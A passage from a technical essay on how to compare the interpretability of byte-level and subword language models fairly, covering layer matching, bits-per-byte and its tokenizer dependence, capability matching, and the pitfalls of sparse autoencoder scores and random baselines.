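Depth should therefore be counted within the main network. Suppose a patch model has three encoder layers, 24 main layers and five decoder layers. Its first main layer is the fourth of 32, or 12.5% of the way through the model. Matching by that percentage would pair it with the third layer of a 24-layer subword model, although its natural counterpart is the first.

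The match is probably weakest at the two ends of the main network. A patch can be longer or shorter than a token, so the first main layers may have more or fewer words left to assemble. Near the output, the decoder can spell the next patch letter by letter, while a subword model has to choose a whole token from its last state. In an H-Net with two stages of chunking, the innermost network works on groups of chunks, which may be longer than most subword tokens. In that case, researchers have to match patch length before they can compare any of its layers with those of a subword model.

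## How can two models with different units be shown to be equally capable?

Even when a researcher has paired the layers well, one model may predict text better than the other, which may make its states easier or harder to interpret. To rule this out, the researcher needs to show that the two models are equally capable. The usual measure is bits per byte (BPB), but two models with the same BPB can have quite different abilities.

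### Does capability affect interpretability scores?

Most of the evidence comes from subword models of different sizes. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write a short description of what each neuron (a single unit in a layer) of a smaller model responds to. A language model then used only that description to predict how strongly the neuron would respond to each token. The description's score was usually the correlation between the predicted and actual responses. The course notes *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) report that scores fell steeply as the size of the explained model increased. OpenAI, where Bills and colleagues did the work, suggests that this may be because later layers are harder to explain.

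Larger models also have more layers and neurons, so this result doesn't isolate capability. Factors other than model size also affect such scores. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) scored descriptions of sparse autoencoder features from two models of similar size. On one measure, the median was 0.81 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.76 for Gemma 2 9B. But the Llama autoencoder had twice as many features, and within Gemma, a larger autoencoder scored 0.76 and a smaller one 0.73.

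Other methods give different trends. *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* (2024) tested ways of tracing a model's answer to parts of its prompt. In larger models, gradient-based methods, which estimate how small changes to the input would change the output, tended to work worse, but asking the model itself worked better. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) reports that four interpretability metrics improved as training compute grew by three orders of magnitude. Its models are specially designed to have understandable representations, so ordinary models may not follow the same trend.

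A researcher therefore can't correct for capability with a general formula. Suppose that in both kinds of model, an explanation score falls by 0.02 for every 0.05 improvement in BPB. A byte model that is 0.05 BPB worse than a subword model would then score 0.02 higher, even if the input unit had no other effect on interpretability. If the explanation method instead worked better on more capable models, the same gap would make the byte model look harder to interpret.

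### What bits per byte measures

Let L be a model's total loss on a text, in bits, B the length of the text in bytes, and N the number of units the model cuts it into. Then

> BPB = L / B = (N / B) × (L / N),

which is the number of units per byte times the number of bits per unit. For a byte model N equals B, so BPB is the same as the loss per unit. For a subword model with K = 4, a loss of 4 bits per token is 1 BPB. Comparing losses per unit would make this model look four times worse than a byte model that encodes the text equally well.

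Now take two untrained models that give every entry in their vocabularies the same probability:

> Byte model, 256 entries: 1 × log₂ 256 = 8 BPB
>
> Subword model, 32,768 entries, K = 4: ¼ × log₂ 32,768 = 15 / 4 = 3.75 BPB

The baker sentence takes 640 bits to encode with the byte model and 300 with the subword model, though neither network has learned anything. The difference comes from the tokenizer. BPE built its vocabulary from frequent sequences in real text, so a random sequence of tokens contains many common words and word parts, unlike a random sequence of bytes, which is mostly gibberish.

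In *Tokenizer Myths and Where to Find Them*, Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) use untrained models to show that BPB depends on the tokenizer, although many papers, including Pagnoni and colleagues' paper on the Byte Latent Transformer, describe it as independent. A larger vocabulary means fewer tokens per byte but more bits per token, and the two changes generally don't cancel. On English web text, the BPB of an untrained model is lowest with a vocabulary of 24,114 entries, at 3.24, and rises to 3.93 with about a million. The vocabulary size that gives the lowest BPB is 504 for Hindi and 117,360 for Russian.

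Shorter sequences alone don't create this advantage. Schaeffer and Koyejo give the example of a tokenizer that cuts text into fixed-length blocks and has an entry for every possible block. With blocks of four bytes, it has 256⁴ entries and each token takes 32 bits, which is again 8 BPB.

Wang and colleagues' fits for plain models with the same layers and text showed that training can remove nearly all of the gap. But the starting points still matter for interpretability. To reach about 1 BPB, the byte network has to save 7 bits per byte and the subword network only 2.75, because the tokenizer accounts for the rest. The byte network saves 1 of its 7 bits just by learning the trivial fact that plain English uses only byte values below 128. It also has to learn which letters form words, so it may contain spelling features that the subword network doesn't need, even when both predict text equally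 well.

### Can another metric replace it?

Schaeffer and Koyejo prove that no metric can have all three of these properties:

- With the tokenizer fixed, only predictions that match the true distribution of text get the best expected score.
- Two models that give every text the same probability get the same score, however they cut the text.
- Untrained models get the same score, whatever their tokenizers.

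The two untrained models above illustrate the proof. The untrained byte model's predictions exactly match the distribution of a text made of random bytes. Another byte model could copy the untrained subword model's predictions. By the first property, the untrained byte model scores better than the copy on this text. By the second, the copy scores the same as the untrained subword model. So the untrained byte model scores better than the untrained subword model, which contradicts the third property.

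Bits per byte (BPB) has the first two properties. Measuring each model's improvement over an untrained model with the same tokenizer would add the third but lose the second. If a byte model and a subword model made identical predictions and both scored 1 BPB, their improvements would be 7 and 2.75 BPB.

Whether untrained models should score the same depends on the question. If the question is which system predicts text better, the tokenizer's contribution should count. BPB correctly includes it by measuring how many bits the tokenizer and network together need per byte of text. BPB also allows fair comparisons between models with the same tokenizer, such as checkpoints from one training run.

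Agreement between metrics can also mislead. A study of vocabulary size defended another metric, which adjusts each token's probability for how common the token is, by reporting a correlation of 0.989 with bits per character. Its models ranged from 33 million to 1.13 billion parameters, and larger models do better on both metrics. When Schaeffer and Koyejo subtracted the average for each model size, the correlation fell to 0.057.

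### Equal BPB with unequal task scores

Schaeffer and Koyejo also compared BPB with task scores, using released models that each had 24 layers and were trained on the same documents, but with 85 different tokenizers. They measured BPB on each task's own text. A negative correlation means that models with lower BPB did better. The last column shows the strongest correlation possible given the random variation between training runs.

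| Task | Correlation with BPB | Limit set by noise |
|---|---|---|
| BLiMP (choosing the grammatical sentence) | +0.02 | 0.90 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | −0.30 | 0.66 |
| MBPP (short programs) | −0.22 | 0.51 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | −0.28 | 0.77 |

Noise can't fully explain correlations this weak. But the models had vocabularies of 64,000 to 200,000 entries, so none was byte-level. They were also similar enough that large differences in BPB were rare, and BPB could be a better guide when models differ more. Schaeffer and Koyejo note that earlier work, using a single recipe and tokenizer, found that models with the same loss reach the same task scores.

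Tomasz Limisiewicz, who led the work on compute-optimal tokenization, replied that researchers should measure BPB on held-out text from the training mixture, where he considers it a good early signal of performance. On these models, BPB on such text had a rank correlation of −0.65 with GSM8K scores, which supports his view. But the correlations with the other three tasks were much weaker, between −0.26 and +0.11. When Schaeffer and Koyejo used multilingual text instead, models with higher BPB did better on BLiMP and MBPP. Whether two models match on BPB may therefore depend on which text the researcher chose.

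Part of the reason is that BPB depends on the probability a model gives the correct answer, while accuracy depends only on whether that probability is higher than those of the other options. Suppose a question has four possible answers. Model A gives the four a total probability of 1/4, puts half of that on the correct answer, and divides the rest among the other three. Model B gives them a total of 1/2, divided equally. Both models give the correct answer a probability of 1/8, which is a loss of 3 bits. But model A ranks the correct answer first, while model B ranks all four equally and can only pick it by chance.

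In Schaeffer and Koyejo's terminology, the format term is the number of bits a model needs to give one of the listed answers at all, and the decision term is the number it needs to choose the correct one among them. In model A these are 2 bits and 1 bit, and in model B they are 1 bit and 2 bits. When several wordings count as the same answer, a third term covers the choice of wording. Schaeffer and Koyejo computed the format and decision terms for 49 released models on four multiple-choice tests, each scored in two ways. A change of tokenizer affected the format term more than the decision term in all eight combinations of test and scoring method, in both collections of models.

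### A byte model and its subword twin

Maliyawala and Lisal also compared the abilities of their closely matched pair, a four-byte patch model and a subword model with a vocabulary of 8,000 tokens. Both have 26 main layers of the same width and were trained on the same documents in the same order, mostly educational web pages with some code and mathematics. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training correction, depended on the number of bytes processed, so both models followed the same schedule.

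To compare them, Maliyawala and Lisal scored both models on the same bytes with the same preceding text:

| Text | Byte-patch model, BPB | Subword model, BPB |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.9634 | 0.9155 |
| Web text | 0.9907 | 0.9448 |
| Code | 0.6563 | 0.6003 |
| Mathematics | 1.1023 | 1.0388 |

The subword model did better on every kind of text. Its overall lead was 0.113 BPB after 2 billion bytes of training and 0.048 after 10 billion, so the capability gap depends on when training stops.

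The result for code also depends on how much context each model gets. The byte model trained on sequences of 2,048 bytes and the subword model on sequences of 512 tokens. The subword model's small vocabulary splits code into tokens of about two bytes, so 512 tokens cover only about 900 bytes of code on average.

| Context for code | Result |
|---|---|
| About 900 bytes for both | Subword model leads by 0.056 BPB |
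| Each model's own training length, about 1,866 and 900 bytes | Byte model leads by 0.024 |
| Windows of 2,048 bytes for both | Byte model leads by 0.174 |

In the last row, the subword model reads sequences more than twice as long as any it trained on, and its BPB on code rises from 0.600 to 0.843. Maliyawala and Lisal therefore don't treat that row as a fair comparison. They prefer the equal contexts in the first row, but acknowledge that these may put the byte model at a disadvantage, since it trained on longer passages of code.

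They also gave both models ten tests of task performance, and the results were mixed. After fine-tuning on character tasks such as reversing or counting letters, the byte model scored 53.7% and the subword model 40.0%. With no fine-tuning and only a few examples in the prompt, they scored 20.8% and 17.8%, a difference within the noise. The subword model did better on factual recall, by 16.5% to 7.0%, and on three of the multiple-choice tests. The remaining tests showed no clear difference. Only the differences in factual recall and fine-tuned character tasks met a stricter standard of significance.

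A scoring error had briefly suggested a different conclusion. On LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, the evaluation code mishandled the space before the answer, and the byte model seemed to lead the subword model by 29.3% to 9.3%. After the correction, the byte model scored 23.6% and the subword model 24.0%. Such an error can easily affect the two kinds of model differently, because a space is a separate unit for a byte model but usually part of a word's token for a subword model.

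Maliyawala and Lisal, who are independent researchers, trained each model only once, so their error bars cover the choice of test documents but not the variation between training runs. The byte model's input vectors also started with a standard deviation of 1, and the subword model's with 0.02. They didn't test whether this matters, so part of the BPB gap could come from the starting values rather than the unit. They have released the code and both models, so other researchers can check the evaluations, but repeating the comparison with equal starting values would require a new training run.

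### When grammar scores match but word knowledge differs

In *Subword models struggle with word learning, but surprisal hides it*, Bunzeck and Zarrieß (2025) tested whether models can tell real words from invented ones. They made each invented word from a real one, such as "monding" from "sending", and checked which of the two a model gave lower surprisal. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability a model assigns to a word, which is also the model's loss on that word.

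Two models built on the GPT-2 design and trained on 100 million words seem equally capable on BLiMP, where the subword model scored 77.8% and the character model 77.4%. But when a common word and a matching non-word each appeared alone after a space, the character model chose the real word 98.7% of the time and the subword model only 35.6%, which is worse than guessing.

Bunzeck and Zarrieß also trained their own small models. In the largest pair, the character model scored 99.0% on common words in isolation, and the subword model scored 83.6%. When the words appeared in suitable sentences, the scores were 99.8% and 92.7%. Bunzeck and Zarrieß say that surprisal in context hides the subword model's weakness, because the sentence helps it predict the real word.

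But their scoring may exaggerate that weakness. They report averaging surprisal over the units of each word. Suppose a subword model's tokenizer keeps "sending" as one token, with a surprisal of 14 bits, and splits "monding" into "mon" and "ding", with surprisals of 12 and 8 bits. The real word is 2⁶ = 64 times as probable, because its total is 14 bits and the non-word's is 20. But the averages are 14 and 10, so the non-word would seem more probable. This can't happen in the character model, because the two strings have the same number of letters.

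In their own subword models, non-words often had more tokens than the real words, and the models preferred non-words early in training. This early preference fits the averaging explanation, because with total surprisal a model that has learned almost nothing should prefer the string with fewer tokens, which is more often the real word. Rescoring the test with total surprisal would show how much of the 35.6% reflects the model's knowledge.

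The order of learning differed too. The character models learned common words quickly and grammar later, while the subword models improved on both at the same time. Partway through training, a character model and a subword model could therefore have the same average score across all the tests, even though one scores higher on words and the other on grammar.

### Matching checkpoints

If the subword twin is better at the end of training, a researcher can look for an earlier checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training) with the same BPB as the finished byte model. Both models come from one experiment, so the researcher avoids the hidden differences between published models.

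But the earlier checkpoint was trained on less text and may lack features for rare names. It also comes from a point when the learning rate was still high. In the twin study, the rate fell to a tenth of its peak by the end of training, and the intermediate checkpoints came before that decline was complete. Models usually improve as the rate falls, and their internal states may also change. The researcher can remove this second problem by training a separate subword model on less text with a complete learning-rate schedule.

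A single match also depends heavily on the measure used to make it. Plotting the interpretability score against capability for many checkpoints of both models is more informative. If the byte and subword points lie on the same curve, capability could account for the difference between the finished models. If one curve is higher at every capability level both models reach, that measure of capability can't explain the whole difference. Repeating the plot with a grammar test or a word test instead of BPB would show whether the conclusion depends on the skill measured.

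### Matching behavior on the task

When a study examines how models perform one task, equal performance on that task matters more than equal bits per byte. For example, a researcher tracing how models recall facts can limit the test to questions that both models answer correctly.

Comparing the models only on examples both get right can leave very few examples. The factual recall test in the twin study has 200 questions. The subword model answered 33 correctly and the byte model 14, so at most 14 questions would remain. These would probably concern well-known facts, which models may recall differently from obscure ones.

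Two models can also answer correctly with different levels of confidence. A model that assigns the right answer a probability of 51% may respond to activation patching quite differently from one that assigns it 99%. The decision term is useful for matching confidence because it compares the correct answer with the same alternatives in both models and ignores the format term. To calculate it, the researcher multiplies the probabilities of all the bytes or tokens in each answer, then divides the correct answer's result by the sum of the results for all the answers.

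Schaeffer and Koyejo's results give some support to this choice. Across 24 tokenizers, the decision term had a rank correlation of −0.89 with accuracy on ARC-Easy, compared with −0.37 for the full cost of the correct answer. On MMLU, a harder exam-style test, the correlations were similar, at −0.43 and −0.47.

### Does matching remove part of the effect?

Capability may mediate the input unit's effect on interpretability, in which case matching models on capability removes part of that effect. For example, reading bytes may make a model worse at recalling facts, which may leave it with simpler features.

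Suppose the finished byte model has an explanation score of 0.60 and the finished subword model 0.52. If an earlier subword checkpoint with the same BPB as the byte model scores 0.57, the difference shrinks from 0.08 to 0.03. A developer who needs the total effect should use 0.08. The 0.03 difference is closer to a direct effect, though it may still reflect the checkpoint's shorter training.

The 0.05 that disappears is an effect of the unit only if the unit caused the capability gap. In the twin study, some of the gap could instead come from the input vectors' starting values, which the researchers could have made equal. Any difference in interpretability caused by those values would be a confound, which the developer would also want to remove. Matching on BPB can't separate the two causes, because the subword checkpoint would have the same BPB either way. Retraining the byte model with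 starting values of 0.02 would show how much of its deficit remains.

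## Do sparse autoencoder scores mean the same for bytes and subwords?

Even when two models are equally capable, their explanation scores may not be comparable. Researchers now often compute these scores for the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained on a model's internal states. The SAE has its own settings and quality scores, most of which are defined per position.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

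An SAE takes a state x, which is a list of d numbers, and turns it into a longer list c that consists mostly of zeros. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, use these equations:

> Encoding: c = ReLU(Mx + b)
>
> Reconstruction: x̂ = Mᵀc
>
> Training loss: ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁

Each row of the matrix M is the direction of one feature. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so each entry of c is either zero or the strength of an active feature. The reconstruction is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by the feature's strength. The first term of the loss penalizes differences between x and its reconstruction. The second term, α times the sum of the strengths, pushes most of them to zero. A newer design, TopK, drops this penalty and keeps only the k strongest features at each position.

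The number of features is d times an expansion factor, so a state of 512 numbers and an expansion factor of 2 give a dictionary of 1,024 features.

Four scores are common:

- **L0** is the average number of active features per position.
- **Variance explained** is 1 minus the squared reconstruction error divided by the total variance of the states.
- **Loss recovered** measures how well the model still predicts text when the reconstruction replaces the original state.
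- **The automated interpretability score** measures how well a written description of a feature predicts where the feature is active.

### Sparsity per position and per byte

Suppose both SAEs have an L0 of 40 and K is 4. The subword model then uses 10 active features per byte of text and the byte model uses 40. For the baker sentence, that makes 800 activations in the subword model and 3,200 in the byte model.

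Lowering the byte model's L0 to 10 would equalize the totals, but it might be too strict. By the later layers, the state at each letter of "bread" may represent the whole word and much of the sentence, and ten features may not be enough to describe that. *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports results for ESM2, a protein model that reads one letter per amino acid. With fewer than ten active features, all three kinds of SAE tested raised the model's prediction loss by about 2.5 to 3.0. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, the increase is close to the total loss from guessing uniformly among the 20 standard amino acids, which is 3.0.

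Too many active features can also do harm. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes an experiment on artificial data with 128 known features. A TopK SAE recovered 98.4% of them with k = 20 but only 23.4% with k = 50. If byte states and subword states contain different numbers of features, the same k could suit one model and be too high for the other.

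Researchers can also count the distinct features in each word. If 30 of the byte model's 40 features stay active throughout " bread" and the other ten change at every byte, the word has 240 activations but only 30 + 6 × 10 = 90 distinct features, compared with 40 in the subword model. A person reading the explanation would have about twice as much to take in, not six times as much.

### Equal dictionaries, unequal capacity

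Before the first layer, a plain byte model has at most 256 states, one for each byte value. An SAE with 256 features could reproduce all of them perfectly with a single active feature at each position. For a subword model with a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, an SAE would need 49,152 features to do the same. If both SAEs have 32,768 features, there are 128 features per byte value and 0.67 per subword token.

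This advantage should shrink in higher layers, where the byte model also has to represent words and their contexts. Equal dictionary sizes may therefore favour the byte model near the input and neither model further up.

Dictionary size alone can change the scores. *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation* (2025) compares dictionaries of about 6,000 and 16,000 features for the language model Gemma-2-2B, using a variant of the SAE. The larger dictionary had a lower reconstruction loss (0.0059 versus 0.0108) and a higher automated interpretability score (0.712 versus 0.688). A gap of 0.02 between a byte model and a subword model could easily come from a difference in dictionary size.

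A comparison of two subword models shows how this can complicate a result. In *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026) compared Pythia-70M, a transformer, with Mamba-130M, which compresses all earlier text into a fixed-size running state. They used an existing SAE for Pythia, with an expansion factor of 64 and 32,768 features, and trained their own for Mamba, with an expansion factor of 16 and 12,288 features. Both models read the same 10 million tokens.

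For each Mamba feature, Nagaraj and colleagues looked for the Pythia feature with the highest Jaccard similarity, which is the number of positions where both features are active divided by the number where at least one is. They counted a similarity above 0.35 as strong alignment, and 99.98% of Mamba's features met this threshold. They also found a Mamba feature that responded to several unrelated kinds of formatting, while its Pythia counterpart responded only to line breaks after times in tables.

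Nagaraj and colleagues concede that the unequal dictionaries could distort both findings. Pythia's larger dictionary has more features that could match, which may inflate the similarity. Mamba's smaller dictionary may combine unrelated patterns into one feature, even if the model represents them separately. They argue that the mixed feature looks too orderly to be a side effect of dictionary size, but acknowledge that only SAEs with equal expansion factors could settle the question.

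The matches are also weaker than the percentage suggests, since the highest similarity was only 0.41. Two unrelated features that are each active at a random 55% of positions would have a similarity of about 0.55 / 1.45 ≈ 0.38. Nagaraj and colleagues did not compare their matches with random pairs of features, so chance could account for some of the alignment.

Byte and subword models also don't share positions, so a researcher comparing them would have to record whether each feature is active anywhere in a word, then compute the similarity over words.

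### How much damage does ablation do?

Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, define loss recovered with three losses. H is the model's normal loss, H_SAE is its loss with the reconstruction in place of the state, and H_zero is its loss with zeros in place of the state:

> loss recovered = (H_zero − H_SAE) / (H_zero − H).

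A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and one no better than zeros scores 0. Some papers instead divide the damage from the reconstruction by the damage from the zeros, which gives 1 minus this score.

Measuring the losses per byte or per token makes no difference, because the unit cancels. But the score still depends on H_zero. Suppose that both models normally have a loss of 1 bit per byte and that the reconstruction raises it to 1.4. Suppose also that zeros leave each model guessing uniformly, like the untrained models in the previous section, at 8 bits per byte for the byte model and 3.75 for the subword model. Then:

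> Byte model: (8 − 1.4) / (8 − 1) = 0.94
>
> Subword model: (3.75 − 1.4) / (3.75 − 1) = 0.85

The reconstructions do equal damage, but the byte model's looks better because zeros hurt that model more.

Most next bytes are easy to predict, which adds to the problem. In the earlier " bread" example, the byte losses totalled 6 bits, nearly all of it at "b" and "r". Ablation that leaves the model guessing uniformly raises the total to 6 × 8 = 48 bits, an increase of 42. A reconstruction that restored normal predictions for the other four bytes but left the model guessing uniformly at "b" and "r" would recover 31.5 of those 42 bits and score 0.75, despite failing at the two bytes that are hard to predict.

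Reporting the increase in bits per byte avoids the ratio. The protein study reports the increase in loss directly, at several levels of sparsity. How the researcher inserts the reconstruction also matters, because replacing the state at every position of the baker sentence introduces 80 errors into the byte model and 20 into the subword model.

In tests of single features, the researcher can leave the reconstruction error out of the experiment. Cunningham and colleagues change only the chosen features and add the difference to the original state:

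> x′ = x + Mᵀ(c′ − c),

where c′ holds the new feature strengths. The part of x that the SAE fails to capture stays in place, so editing all six bytes of " bread" doesn't add six reconstruction errors.

### Text for training and for descriptions

If both SAEs train on 100 million states, the subword SAE covers about 400 million bytes of text and the byte SAE covers 100 million. A rare name therefore appears in about a quarter as many contexts in the byte SAE's training data, although a five-letter name supplies five byte states each time it occurs.

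Giving both SAEs the same text solves that problem, but the byte SAE then trains on four times as many states. The researcher can train the subword SAE on the text four times so that both get the same number of updates.

Which features get discarded also depends on the unit. *SATFormer* (2026), which introduces a modified transformer, drops features with fewer than ten activations and features active at more than 0.5% of positions. If a word makes up 1% of the tokens in a text, a subword feature for it would be dropped. A byte feature active only at the word's last letter would be kept, because at about four bytes per token it would be active at only about 0.25% of positions. A byte feature active at every byte of " bread" would reach the ten-activation minimum after two occurrences, while a subword feature would need ten.

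The language model that writes the descriptions also needs equal amounts of text for byte and subword features. If each example covers 32 positions, a subword example has about 128 bytes, more than the whole baker sentence. A byte example ends at "The baker reopened the old mill," and leaves out the bread, which the feature could be responding to.

Longer examples don't remove every disadvantage. Cunningham and colleagues note that language models sometimes struggle to describe features that depend on the tokens before or after the active one. At the final "d" of "bread", nearly everything that identifies the word comes earlier. Current language models may be better at this, but most still take subwords as input, and marking a single letter in an example may split the word into different tokens than usual. Showing the same passages for both models and marking whole words would make the tasks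 more alike.

### High scores from untrained networks

An automated interpretability score can be high even if the model has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, all of which read subwords. They compared the trained models with several random versions:

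- the model as it was before training
- a version with all weights replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance as the trained ones
- a version with the same replacement everywhere except the input and output vocabulary tables
- a control that kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random input vector every time it occurred.

Most of their SAEs had an expansion factor of 64 and kept 32 features active. They sampled 100 features from each SAE and used Llama 3.1 70B to write the descriptions. In fuzzing, their main test, the language model receives a passage with marked tokens and uses the description to classify the marks as correct or incorrect. The score is the probability that the model ranks a correctly marked example above an incorrectly marked one, so random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

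For Pythia-6.9B, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped across layers, while the control stayed near 0.5. In the smallest models, however, the random versions scored relatively low. Reconstruction scores were broadly similar in the trained and random versions. Loss recovered is not a useful measure for a random model, which predicts badly with or without the SAE. Changing the dictionary size and the number of active features in Pythia-160M gave similar results.

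Heap and colleagues think the features themselves differ. To measure this, they took the passages where each feature was most active and added up its strength on each distinct token. If p(t) is token t's share of the total, the token-distribution entropy is

> −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t).

A feature active only on " bread" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one spread evenly over eight tokens has 3 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose with depth, as it should if later features are more abstract. In the random models, it was usually lower and did not rise in the same way, because most features responded to one or a few tokens. Heap and colleagues conclude only that average description scores are not enough to show that SAEs find something of interest in trained models.

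This entropy measure would also need adjusting for bytes. A feature spread evenly over the six bytes of " bread" has an entropy of log₂ 6 ≈ 2.6 bits, though it represents one word. A past-tense feature that is active only at the final "d" of "opened", "walked" and "baked" has an entropy of 0, though it covers many verbs. Adding up each feature's strength by word instead of by byte corrects both problems, giving the first feature an entropy of 0 and the second an entropy above 0.

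### Does the tokenizer make features easy to describe?

The random models suggest another difference between subwords and bytes. As in the probing tests on untrained models, tokens in the first three random versions still have distinct vectors, so an SAE can find a feature for " bread" that is accurately described as "the word bread". This feature is meaningful because of the tokenizer, not the network. A byte model has to compute the word from its letters, so its word features would be better evidence of learning.

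This is a hypothesis. Testing it would take an SAE study of a byte or character model trained on ordinary text, and none seems to have been published. The hypothesis doesn't predict a low description score for a random byte model, because such a model should have features for single letters, and "the letter q" is as easy to describe as "the word bread". Among the first five features in one of Cunningham and colleagues' dictionaries, those described as the letter "W" and the number "5" scored 0.55 and 0.57, while one for legal terms scored 0.19. Five features are too few to prove much, but they illustrate how a score can favour simple patterns.

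Protein models provide the closest test so far. Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, trained SAEs on a small ESM-2 model and compared the features with 433 biological concepts, such as binding sites. They found up to 2,548 features per layer that matched a concept. When they shuffled the model's weights, no features matched a concept, but hundreds were strongly associated with single amino acids. The hypothesis predicts a similar pattern for a random byte model, which should have letter features but no word features. However, the study didn't include a version of the model that read larger units, and amino acids aren't letters of a written language.

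Simon and Zou also had to correct for the unit. One feature was active at two positions in a type of protein region that is hundreds of amino acids long, and nowhere else. Its recall, the share of cases found, was only 0.011 when every amino acid in those regions counted as a case. They therefore measured recall per region, which raised it to 1, and measured precision, the share of activations that are correct, per amino acid. Similarly, a byte feature active only at the final "d" of " bread" has a recall of 1/6 if every byte counts and 1 if every word counts.

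Later work has applied SAEs to much larger protein models. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) applies an SAE to a model with 6 billion parameters. The SAE has 16,384 features, 64 of them active at each amino acid, and GPT-5 agents described every feature. SAEs can therefore work on large letter-level models, but having a description for every feature doesn't show that the descriptions are accurate.

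Chess models provide another partial test. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained models to predict game transcripts one character at a time, using a 32-character vocabulary. Karvonen and colleagues later trained SAEs on one of these models and on an Othello model that reads each move as one token. They used two scores based on facts about the board, such as "there is a knight on f3". Coverage takes the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of the best feature for each fact and averages these scores across facts. Reconstruction measures how well the most precise features together recover the board.

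| | Chess, coverage | Chess, reconstruction | Othello, coverage | Othello, reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on random model | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE on trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probe on trained model | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The random Othello model has higher coverage than the random chess model. Its more meaningful tokens may help the SAE, but differences in how often the facts are true could produce the gap even if the type of token had no effect. A disc of a given colour is on a given square much more often than a particular chess piece is, and common facts are easier to match by accident. For example, a feature that is always active has an F1 of 0.40 for a fact that is true 25% of the time and 0.08 for one that is true 4% of the time.

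These scores separate trained from random models in both games, unlike the description scores for Pythia. Heap and colleagues suggest that the data explain this difference, because useful concepts in board games may not be rare in the way that words are. The type of score could matter just as much, since "the letter N" can describe a feature perfectly without locating a knight. Karvonen and colleagues took states only from the position just before each of White's moves, so their results don't show what an SAE would learn from every character.

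The chess results also show why the usual scores aren't enough to choose a dictionary. SAEs with 4,096 and 8,192 features did equally well on L0 and loss recovered, but the larger ones did better on the board tests.

### Sweeps and random baselines

No single setting gives a fair comparison between bytes and subwords, so researchers need to train SAEs over a range of settings. SAEs matched on L0 alone can still score very differently. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) compares eight types of SAE on an Othello model, each with an L0 as close as possible to 219, and their board reconstruction scores range from 0.464 to 0.938. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) studies how results change with sparsity, dictionary size and the size of the language model, and finds regular scaling laws. If the same is true of byte models, a few settings would be enough to draw each curve of results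 against settings.

For instance, the researcher could train subword SAEs with 20, 40 and 80 active features and byte SAEs with 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80. The researcher can then compare the subword SAE with 40 to the byte SAE with 40, which matches its sparsity per position, and to the byte SAE with 10, which matches its sparsity per byte. If the byte model scores higher in both comparisons, its advantage is unlikely to come from how the researcher counted sparsity. Repeating the sweep with several dictionary sizes would test the other main setting.

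Each model also needs its own random baseline. The version that keeps the trained token embeddings is unsuitable because it leaves the subword model with learned vectors for whole words and the byte model with learned vectors only for single bytes. Also randomizing the embeddings removes the subword model's advantage, although each token still has its own vector.

Suppose the description scores are:

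| | Trained | Random | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subword model | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.02 |
| Byte model | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 |

The subword model has the higher score, but training raised the byte model's score more. The size of these changes doesn't measure how much each model learned. A trained subword model may have replaced thousands of single-token features with abstract ones that are harder to describe, and its average score would then hardly change however much it had learned.

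## Is there a measure of interpretability that does not depend on the input unit?

Sparse autoencoder scores need many adjustments before they can compare bytes with subwords, because most of them count something per position. A measure that avoided positions altogether would be simpler to use. It would have to meet three requirements:

- Text: it scores something that both models share, such as a word, a sentence or an answer.
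- Baseline: untrained models get a known score, and the same one whatever units they read.
- Regrouping: the score stays the same if someone relabels the units without changing the computation.

Regrouping means listing the states at several positions as one larger state. For example, if a flat byte model has 1,024 numbers in each state, the four states for "mill" become one state of 4,096 numbers. The network still does the same arithmetic and gives every text the same probability, so a score that changes was partly measuring how the researcher grouped the states. L0, the number of active features per state, fails this test because 40 active features at each of four positions become 160 at one.

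A measure can easily meet some of these requirements but not all of them. Bits per byte, for example, is defined on the text and does not depend on how the text is grouped into units, but untrained byte and subword models start from different values.

### Attributions pooled to words

Input attribution scores each input unit by how much it contributed to the model's answer. Summing these scores within each word seems to make two models comparable, since the baker sentence has the same 17 words for both.

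But a word's total can still depend on the unit. A unit's Shapley value, a common kind of attribution, is its average effect on the answer when the units are added to an empty input one at a time, in every possible order. Suppose that a model gives a certain answer only if "us" and "bread" are both complete. If each word is one token, each gets a value of 1/2. In a byte model, each of the seven letters gets 1/7, so "us" gets 2/7 and "bread" gets 5/7. The byte model therefore seems to rely mostly on "bread", even though both models need both words.

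Researchers often check an attribution by deleting the units it ranks highest and recording how far the probability of the answer falls. A large fall suggests the attribution is faithful, meaning it picks out the input the model uses.

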